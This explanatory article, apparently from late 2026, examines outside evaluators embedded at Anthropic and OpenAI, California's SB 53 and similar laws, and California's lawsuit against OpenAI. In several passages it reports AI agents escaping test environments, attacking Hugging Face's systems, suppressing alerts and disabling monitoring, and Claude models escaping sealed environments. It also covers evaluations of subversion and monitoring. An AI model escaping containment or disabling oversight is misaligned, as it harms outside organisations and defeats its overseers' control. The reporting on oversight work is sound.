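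Anthropic may soon revise the policy again. Co-founder Sam McCandlish promised in early November to publish a report on how the company measures up to it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic is considering an update meant to keep humans in control of how it develops frontier models. This time, the company would be changing its rules after saying that the threshold was met, so readers could compare the new text with what the policy required of Anthropic on 10 November.

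## What became of the 2026 pledge to let outside evaluators work inside the companies?

By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had, by its own account, done most of what Amodei pledged in September, while OpenAI's arrangements were narrower than Altman had promised. Six people from METR were working inside Anthropic with roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff. OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations, and one of them, the research lab Transluce, wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

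Outsiders can track this pledge more easily than most because some of the evaluators publish their own terms. Apollo Research and Transluce have each described what they are allowed to see at OpenAI, so readers don't have to rely on the company's description. By contrast, only OpenAI knew how much computing power its superalignment team received.

### What Amodei and Altman promised

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". "Ongoing" rules out a short visit before a release. "Employee-like" is vaguer, but employees can usually ask a colleague a question without getting approval first, and they can follow discussions outside their own project.

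Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) gave more detail. Embedded evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and speak directly to employees. Anthropic expected them to verify that it was keeping its safety commitments.

In a much shorter reply, Altman promised only that OpenAI would follow suit. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) attributes the phrase "employee-like access" to him. Whether he used the phrase matters little, since it was the central term of the proposal he agreed to follow. As reported, he listed no exceptions.

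### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. The six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk.

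Customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture (the design of the network) are off limits to the evaluators. The exclusion of architecture matters most for safety work. Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but says it will generally try to share architectural details when they are important enough. The concern is reasonable, since METR agreed to work inside OpenAI a month later. METR also has to keep the team's work from its own researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

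Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the two sides defined beforehand. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

METR already had considerable access before the pledge. For its review of a pilot risk report in 2025, METR received unredacted internal material, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's February 2026 report and on answers to more than two dozen questions. But a reviewer who sends questions learns mainly about what it thought to ask. A team working inside the company with access to its systems can also find problems that nobody had mentioned,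 provided that staff talk to it as freely as Anthropic says they may.

Anthropic is still the only source for that proviso. METR didn't immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. But METR could publicly contradict Anthropic if the access turned out to be worse than described, which gives the company some reason to describe it accurately.

#### SecureBio and Accenture

Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

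| Tier | What evaluators see | Can they publish freely? | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | No, they need Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Yes, subject to redactions that they may challenge publicly | None reported |
| Third | Employee-like access | Much the same as in the second tier | METR |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. SecureBio published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the current review.

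Accenture's role is less settled. In September, Anthropic named the consultancy as an embedded evaluator, with its AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Faculty's tasks include red-teaming models, assessing whether they behave as intended and testing safeguards. The announcement suggested that Accenture would be the first evaluator with employee-like access. A month later, however, METR was the only evaluator in the top tier, and Anthropic described its other partnerships as being at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

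Anthropic compares its approach to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but concedes that the comparison isn't perfect. One large difference is that bank examiners work for an authority with legal powers, while METR can only advise the company and tell the public what it found.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and partly trained versions of models, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each organisation has a separate task. A dash in the table marks a term that the announcements and news reports do not specify.

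| Assessor | Task | People and time | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | Six people for four months | Staff selected by OpenAI | Two reports, after possible redactions |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; test its monitoring | — | — | After possible redactions |
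| Transluce | Assess OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | Researchers approved by OpenAI | One report, after possible redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | — | — | Findings as the work progresses |

#### Apollo Research

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) focuses on subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment, its successors' alignment, or the controls on any of them. Apollo will check whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

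The evaluators' access covers agreed claims, particular models and set periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI may withhold information if providing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. OpenAI agreed not to withhold information merely because it was unfavourable.

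Apollo may propose employees to interview, but OpenAI decides who goes on the list. If someone who isn't on the list approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which also include an attestation rule for what employees tell Apollo. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system had stopped working for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't repeat what the engineer said.

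There's a case for such a rule, because one engineer may be mistaken and a formal statement is better evidence than a casual remark. But it gives OpenAI a say over the evidence that is hardest to get any other way. Apollo's right to disclose a refusal reduces this problem, since frequent refusals would make OpenAI look bad.

#### Transluce, METR and Goodfire

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of Transluce's pilot in unusual detail. Transluce's staff will be able to query a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw reasoning. They will also see selected alignment tests, many records from earlier training and testing, and documents in which OpenAI argues that a model is safe. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI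 declined.

The agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models, even though OpenAI says the programme focuses on models during training and internal use. OpenAI may also request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information", a much wider category than the one Anthropic described for METR. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted findings, so someone besides OpenAI's managers will read them. Transluce can also take disputes to the committee.

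METR seems to have more freedom than the other assessors, though within a narrow area. Inside the selected training run, it would set its own priorities and decide which experiments to try. OpenAI's wording is tentative in places. It "intends" to conduct both assessments with METR and has only "preliminarily agreed" to the one on monitoring. A footnote also acknowledges that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had outlined in its own proposal, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

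Goodfire's work is the furthest from an outside audit. Its researchers will help monitor and debug training runs, and their main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well improve the models, but it does little to show the public whether OpenAI is keeping its promises.

Taken together, the programme is still a big expansion. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers investigated, with six days on site according to Mother Jones, or at most 18 person-days. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, they'll have about

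6 × 4 × 21 = 504

working days, which is 28 times as many, before counting the other three organisations.

### How the two companies compare with the pledge

The table below compares Anthropic's arrangement with METR and OpenAI's four agreements against the pledge, as they stood in early December 2026. The marks for Anthropic rely heavily on its own description.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
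| Ongoing presence | **Unknown.** METR started in October; no end date reported | **Not met.** The two pilots with known lengths last six weeks and four months; Transluce expects a follow-up in 2027 |
| Breadth of access | **Met.** Similar to its own risk teams, with three exclusions | **Partly met.** Sensitive material, but only for agreed models, runs and questions |
| Staff interviews | **Met.** Staff may talk to METR as to a colleague | **Partly met.** Approved staff for some assessors |
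| Internal messages | **Unknown.** METR has internal tools, but reports don't mention messages | **Not met.** No assessor has access to Slack, according to a critic |
| Choice of questions | **Unknown.** METR may report on risks, incidents and practices, but it isn't clear who sets its agenda | **Partly met.** METR chooses within one training run; Apollo tests four agreed claims |
| Right to publish | **Met for METR.** No veto; narrow redactions. SecureBio needs approval | **Partly met.** Reports allowed, with wider redactions and a ban on some subjects |
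| Funding and conflicts of interest | **Partly met.** Anthropic pays Accenture, a business partner | **Partly met.** Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI has rules on disclosing conflicts |

Only the first four rows follow directly from the words "ongoing, employee-like access". The last two come from Anthropic's 15 October statement that evaluators need expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Altman had promised to match the September pledge, so OpenAI's weaker publication terms are a fair criticism of the programme but poor evidence that he broke his promise. The limits on access and interviews are much better evidence.

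### Has OpenAI gone back on Altman's promise?

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes to their access" and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She added that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where an assessor might see staff raise a problem that never reaches a report. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called Altman's September statement "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

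Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but he concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as support for the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's promise. The Accord calls only for an outside auditor or evaluator, so the November agreements could satisfy it and still fall well short of employee-like access. If OpenAI now measures itself against the Accord alone, it has replaced Altman's promise with an easier one without saying so.

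OpenAI told NPR that there were currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expected to "deepen these relationships over time". It said assessors could ask to speak to people not yet on the approved list and could seek official statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

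The industry has no agreed standard, as Anthropic also wrote in September, but evaluators had already proposed terms. METR called for private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about limits on access in a proposal published on 14 October. Transluce plans to document its conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. Even without an agreed standard, Anthropic gave METR broader access a month before OpenAI's announcement.

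OpenAI's approach has some advantages. It brings in four organisations, while only one has full access at Anthropic, and an assessor with a specific claim to test may reach a clearer answer than a team with a general brief. A company that had just been through a serious security incident might also want to start with narrow permissions. These are decent reasons to begin with a pilot, though Altman could have mentioned a pilot when he made the promise.

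Since he set no deadline, OpenAI can still keep the pledge. As of early December, it is fairest to say that the company has partly followed through. Transluce says it and OpenAI have agreed that they intend to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027, with "broader and deeper embedded access", but they haven't settled the details. If those assessors still can't approach ordinary employees or read internal discussions, it will be hard to keep calling the limits temporary.

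### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI's promise came under suspicion before the company announced any terms. In early October it fired three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson said they had violated "our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

Two of the three, Korbak and Mikita Balesni, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face incident. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. He feared this would let OpenAI cut corners on safety in private.

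OpenAI disputed that characterization. It said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalizing contracts with them. About five weeks later, it announced four agreements.

The two accounts of the dismissals may describe the same conduct. An employee who showed an evaluator a confidential document without permission would have been helping the evaluator and might also have broken the company's rules. Judging whether dismissal was reasonable requires knowing what the three employees opened or shared and what they thought they were allowed to do. Neither side's public statements establish this, and both sides have an interest in how the public sees the dismissals.

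Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings expose the risks of that approach. He helps AI whistleblowers speak out, so he isn't neutral, but the October dismissals could discourage staff from talking to evaluators even if OpenAI was within its rights. Staff on Apollo's approved list at least know that the company has authorised the conversation. The deterrent could be stronger for other staff, who know that OpenAI will hear about the contact before any substantive discussion.

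### Who chooses and pays the evaluators?

Companies decide which evaluators to invite, and no law requires them to invite any. Evaluators therefore bargain from a weak position, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes. If an evaluator demands too much, the company may give access to a more accommodating evaluator instead.

The right to publish was one of the main disputes. In the week of Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared findings might leak trade secrets. A person familiar with the matter said Anthropic had recently become more open in the negotiations. The final agreement with METR is consistent with that account. It also suggests that Anthropic's generous terms resulted partly from the evaluators' persistence or the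 prospect of bad publicity, as well as from Amodei's original intentions.

Trade secrets are a difficulty because the details of how a company trained a model may be commercially valuable and also explain why the model misbehaves. An evaluator that can't publish such details may have to ask readers to accept its conclusion without the evidence. The evaluator's right to criticize redactions helps readers judge how much is missing.

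#### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators objected to any firm serving as an AI company's embedded evaluator while doing other major business with it. Accenture doesn't meet that standard. It has run a joint business group with Anthropic since the two announced a partnership in December 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

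Anthropic's own, looser condition is that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is a large consultancy with many other clients, so it might pass that test. But a harsh report on Claude could hurt the business the two companies run together.

Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, and said in the same announcement that pooled or government money would be better, although neither source exists yet. The company deserves credit for pointing this out, but it could have chosen an evaluator with fewer commercial ties in the meantime.

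Money may be part of the reason it didn't. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, a large sum for a non-profit but much less than Accenture can spend. If evaluation grows quickly, organisations that already sell services to AI companies may be best able to expand.

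Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding. The company would not be paying its evaluators, but their independence could still be in question because their donors may have views or investments of their own.

#### Payment at OpenAI

Transluce and its staff are taking no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are legitimate concerns, but a company could use the same power to keep out a known critic.

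The financial terms for Apollo, METR and Goodfire are less clear. Goodfire reportedly turned down an acquisition offer. Mowshowitz, citing The Information, writes that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire wants to stay independent, but it may still find it hard to audit a potential buyer impartially. OpenAI's protocols cover conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which could address this problem if they are strict enough.

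An evaluator can also refuse to give a company the assessment it wants. Apollo Research declined to provide any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to the list of past work in its *Scheming research*. Refusing would be harder for an evaluator with no income besides what the company pays it.

### What Google, Meta and xAI have done

Google, Meta and xAI didn't make the September pledge, so they haven't broken it. CNBC reports that most of the largest American technology companies supported the idea of embedded evaluators, but that is an endorsement, not a pledge. Google, Meta and xAI all signed the Accord later in September, but it doesn't call for employee-like access.

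None of the three seems to have announced an arrangement like METR's at Anthropic by early December. They do let outsiders test models, as when Apollo assessed Meta's Muse Spark in May 2026. Such tests can reveal how a model behaves, but they don't let the tester see how the company decides what to do about it.

### The first reports

No embedded team appears to have published its findings yet. Transluce's six weeks would end in mid-January 2027 if the team started on time, and Apollo hadn't given a start date when it announced its pilot. METR's earlier review of Anthropic's August Risk Report drew on confidential material, but there's no clear sign that the embedded team's new access contributed to that review.

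METR is also investigating incidents in which Claude models got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into outside organizations' systems, according to Tom's Guide. METR's report would be an early test of Anthropic's promise not to veto findings, particularly if it criticizes the company's conduct.

More access alone won't produce reliable answers. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to use tests to learn much about how a model will behave in other settings. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. An evaluator could get everything it asked for and still miss something important, so reports will be most useful where evaluators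 explain which questions they couldn't answer.

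## Can the law hold a company to its safety statements?

American states have two main ways to enforce a company's safety statements. They can pass a law that makes a company publish a safety framework and follow it, as California did in 2025. They can also treat a false safety claim like any other misleading business statement. California is doing this in a suit it filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, the day the company announced its outside assessors. The suit is partly over what OpenAI had told the public about the safety of its testing, and no court has ruled on it yet.

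### What SB 53 requires

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025). The law took effect in January 2026, and its main duties apply to frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Subject | What the developer must do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it, put it into practice and comply with it | The company chooses its own thresholds and can change them if it publishes its reasons |
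| Report on each new model | Publish its risk assessments, their results and any part outsiders played | It may redact trade secrets and security details |
| False statements | Make no materially false or misleading claim about catastrophic risk or about following its framework | Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt |
| Critical safety incidents | Tell the state within 15 days, or the authorities within 24 hours if the danger is imminent | The reports are confidential |
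| Whistleblowers | Provide an anonymous channel and don't retaliate | Only staff who work on these risks have this protection |
| Penalty | Pay up to $1 million per violation | Only the attorney general can sue for it |

A system card can serve as the report on a new model, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) points out, so companies that already published thorough cards had little to add. Whistleblowers can sue on their own behalf and recover their legal fees, according to another firm, Latham & Watkins.

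SB 53 protects whistleblowers who make disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it doesn't cover disclosures to outside evaluators. An employee who took a concern to one of OpenAI's visiting investigators might therefore have no claim under the law. Two of the people OpenAI dismissed in October believe they were punished for doing this.

The most important change is that a company now has to comply with its own framework. A company that ignored its framework under the Seoul commitments risked bad publicity, and under SB 53 it also risks a fine. But the law doesn't say how strict a framework has to be, so a company with a strict framework has more ways to break the law than one with a weak framework.

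Lawmakers also defined the risks narrowly. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists the kinds of event that can count as catastrophic, including cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. An event counts only if it risks killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Critics told CalMatters (2025) that this definition leaves out harms such as disinformation and discrimination.

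Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to the legislative summary hosted by the law firm Sidley, so the public would have no way of checking whether a company had reported every incident on time.

### A dispute over one sentence

As of early December 2026, the attorney general doesn't appear to have brought a case under SB 53. The best-known accusation came in February from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, over OpenAI's programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as high risk for cybersecurity. According to Fortune (2026), the group said OpenAI's framework required safeguards against such a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before release.

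OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said these safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests hadn't shown that GPT-5.3-Codex could. But it also called its own wording "ambiguous", according to Fortune, and said it had tried to clarify what it meant.

OpenAI may well have meant this all along, but it wrote the sentence, and the ambiguity would help it in court. The state would have to prove that the company broke its framework, and showing that one reasonable reading was stricter would not be enough. The exemption for good-faith statements would also help OpenAI. Unclear writing can therefore reduce a company's legal exposure under SB 53, even if nobody at the company intends that.

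### How other laws compare

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since 2 August 2026. Developers of the riskiest models have to assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. Companies that signed the Code of Practice can show compliance by following it, which includes writing and implementing a safety framework. Meta didn't sign, so it has to show compliance another way.

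The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. A regulator can also request documents and run its own evaluations of a model, so it doesn't have to rely on what the company publishes.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

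California requires a company to describe any part outsiders played in its assessments, but a company that involved no one can comply by saying so. Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires an outside audit, so someone other than the company at least compares its conduct with its framework. The chemical industry's experience with certification suggests that an audit may not change that conduct.

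Companies may also challenge disclosure laws in court. xAI has sued to block a different California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to Bahrad Sokhansanj, who wrote about the case for the Institute for Law & AI, xAI argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, and that it also forces the company to give away trade secrets. He expects companies to be able to reuse these arguments against other transparency laws. OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries without suing.

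### California v. OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems over about two and a half days. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). In the lawsuit that followed, he accuses the company of misleading the public as well as endangering it.

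#### The statements and the alleged facts

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes several assurances from OpenAI and contrasts them with alleged facts. The table adds one allegation about agents disabling their monitoring, which comes from later in the complaint and is reported in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

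| OpenAI's assurance, as the state describes it | What the state alleges |
|---|---|
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It removed or left out safeguards while training and testing models, and went on with experiments despite evidence that its protections were too weak |
| It monitored its models robustly | It learned of the attack from the victim; in October it reported that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring |
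| Its test environments were secure enough to contain the models | Hundreds of agents got out; OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing |
| It ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight | In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources |

The claim of constant oversight looks the most promising for the state. It describes what OpenAI was doing at the time, and the company's own records should show whether anyone was watching. If agents were outside the test environment for weeks and nobody noticed, OpenAI will find it hard to call its oversight constant. But much depends on OpenAI's exact words, because "strict control" and "constant oversight" are the state's summary.

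The allegation about missing safeguards is weaker on its own. Removing safeguards is consistent with careful testing if the test environment contains the model, and Britain's safety institute also tested GPT-6 Astra without its cyber safeguards. The October report on monitoring describes a weakness that OpenAI found that month, which doesn't show that a statement from the spring was false when OpenAI made it.

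Bonta has called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are cases in which OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor. The state blames OpenAI for the uncertainty, saying the company hasn't described all the incidents it knows about.

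#### The two legal claims

California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state uses it against both OpenAI's statements and its conduct, in particular letting agents into other organisations' systems without permission.

The second claim is public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms a whole community, such as polluting a river. The state argues that unsafe testing exposes everyone who relies on connected computers to harm that outweighs the tests' social value. This claim doesn't depend on anything OpenAI said, so it could continue even if a judge decided that all of the company's assurances were too vague to be misleading.

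The state wants a court order changing how OpenAI works, the return of money or property obtained through unfair competition, and any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also asks for a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, or up to $5,000 per violation in total.

How a court counts violations makes an enormous difference. If it counted 80 losses of control, the maximum would be

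80 × $5,000 = $400,000

which OpenAI would hardly notice. If it counted a million customers who saw a misleading statement, the maximum would be $5 billion. California judges have accepted large counts before. In 2022, an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

#### OpenAI's answer

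OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to target OpenAI alone for a problem every major AI lab has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said that since the attack, the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with misaligned model activity, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards.

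This argument has some merit. TRT Haber's *California, Hugging Face saldırısı nedeniyle OpenAI'a dava açtı* reports that Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed similar attacks by their own models, and that California's lawsuit is the first of its kind by a state. But other companies' failures don't show that OpenAI's statements about its own testing were accurate. OpenAI's actions after July are more relevant to whether a judge needs to order changes than to its earlier statements.

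The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated with the investigation. The state accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI says it was open with the attorney general's office and responded to its requests.

These are all allegations that no court has yet tested. Bonta defended the suit in his newsletter on 22 November (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026), but no further filings had been reported by early December.

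#### Why not use SB 53?

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, and news reports don't mention a separate claim under SB 53. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because breaking another law can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

Bonta doesn't seem to have explained the choice. The closest thing to an explanation came from Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. He said at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for an incident report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

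SB 53 covers four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody has reported any of these from the Hugging Face attack. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it. Agents that suppress monitoring alerts inside OpenAI come closer to that description than the attack does. Because reports are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported those agents to the state.

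Snow's answer concerns only the duty to report. The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". That could breach SB 53 if those policies were part of OpenAI's published framework, but the state would have to connect the failure to a catastrophic risk as the law defines it, and could win only a fine. The Unfair Competition Law has no billion-dollar threshold, and it lets a judge order changes and take away profits. These advantages seem the most likely reason the state chose it, though this is a guess.

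Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks California should have kept his earlier bill, SB 1047, Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under that bill's duty of reasonable care, the state could have asked whether OpenAI tested its models carefully enough, whatever the company had promised.

### What makes a safety statement deceptive

Under the Unfair Competition Law, the attorney general has to show that a statement was likely to deceive a reasonable member of its audience. He doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone believed the statement or lost money. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have also had to show that they themselves lost money or property.

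Judges distinguish statements that people can check from puffery, the legal term for vague praise that no sensible person relies on. The wording therefore affects how much a plaintiff has to prove, as these invented examples show:

| Statement | What a plaintiff would need |
|---|---|
| "A person monitors every test." | One test without a monitor, if it matters to the audience |
| "A person will monitor every test." | Evidence that the company didn't intend to do this, or had no reasonable basis for saying it |
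| "We aim to monitor every test." | Evidence that it wasn't really trying |
| "Safety is our highest priority." | Probably more than any plaintiff could find |

Breaking a promise doesn't prove that the promise was a lie. A company may have intended to monitor its tests and then run out of staff. OpenAI's 20% compute promise would therefore be hard to challenge as deceptive, even with good evidence that the superalignment team never got the compute. Deception is easier to argue if a company repeats a promise it knows it isn't keeping, because it is then also misrepresenting what it currently does.

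The health insurer Cigna said it was committed to following regulations, but it had serious compliance failures. In Singh v. Cigna, a 2019 case about statements to investors, a federal appeals court held that the company's claims were too generic for investors to rely on. Many of the broadest statements in AI companies' safety pledges are no more specific.

A statement also has to be material, meaning important enough to affect what its audience does. California could have trouble showing this, because someone choosing a chatbot may not care how its maker tests models that aren't on sale. The state can reply that business customers care whether a supplier loses control of its software, particularly since the state also alleges that OpenAI's agents got administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

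Claims about the product itself fit deception law better. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, alleging that they had falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe, according to the Florida Attorney General's statement. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that the ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence and, against OpenAI, fraudulent misrepresentation. People rely partly on such assurances when they decide whether to use ChatGPT or let their children use it. At least eight states had sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users by the time California filed its suit about testing.

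### The Federal Trade Commission

The U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices nationwide. Under its 1983 policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material to their choices. The FTC has often used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Many of those companies had no legal duty to publish a policy, but once they did, consumers were entitled to rely on it. The FTC could treat an AI company's safety framework the same way.

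The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it negotiates an order with the company and can seek large penalties if the company violates that order. Facebook agreed to a privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated the order. An AI company that misled the public about safety might therefore pay nothing at first, but it could face a large penalty for its next false statement.

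Reuters reported on 30 September 2026 that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC doesn't appear to have announced any charges since. The FTC can use an inquiry to demand internal documents, evidence outsiders usually lack, but the inquiry may end without the public learning what the documents contain.

### Will companies promise less?

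If a company can be sued over "a person monitors every test" but not over "safety is our highest priority", its lawyers will prefer the second. The best real example is a suit against Nike under the same California law. In the late 1990s Nike used letters and press releases to defend the working conditions in its suppliers' factories, and an activist sued, calling the statements false. In 2002 California's Supreme Court let the case go ahead. Nike then withheld its next corporate responsibility report from the public, citing the case, and settled in 2003 for $1.5 million.

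But Nike started publishing again in 2005, with a report that listed its supplier factories, which it had previously kept secret. By then, California voters had stopped people who hadn't lost anything from bringing such suits. Nike's silence and its return both fit the idea that liability discourages disclosure, though pressure from campaigners may also explain the return.

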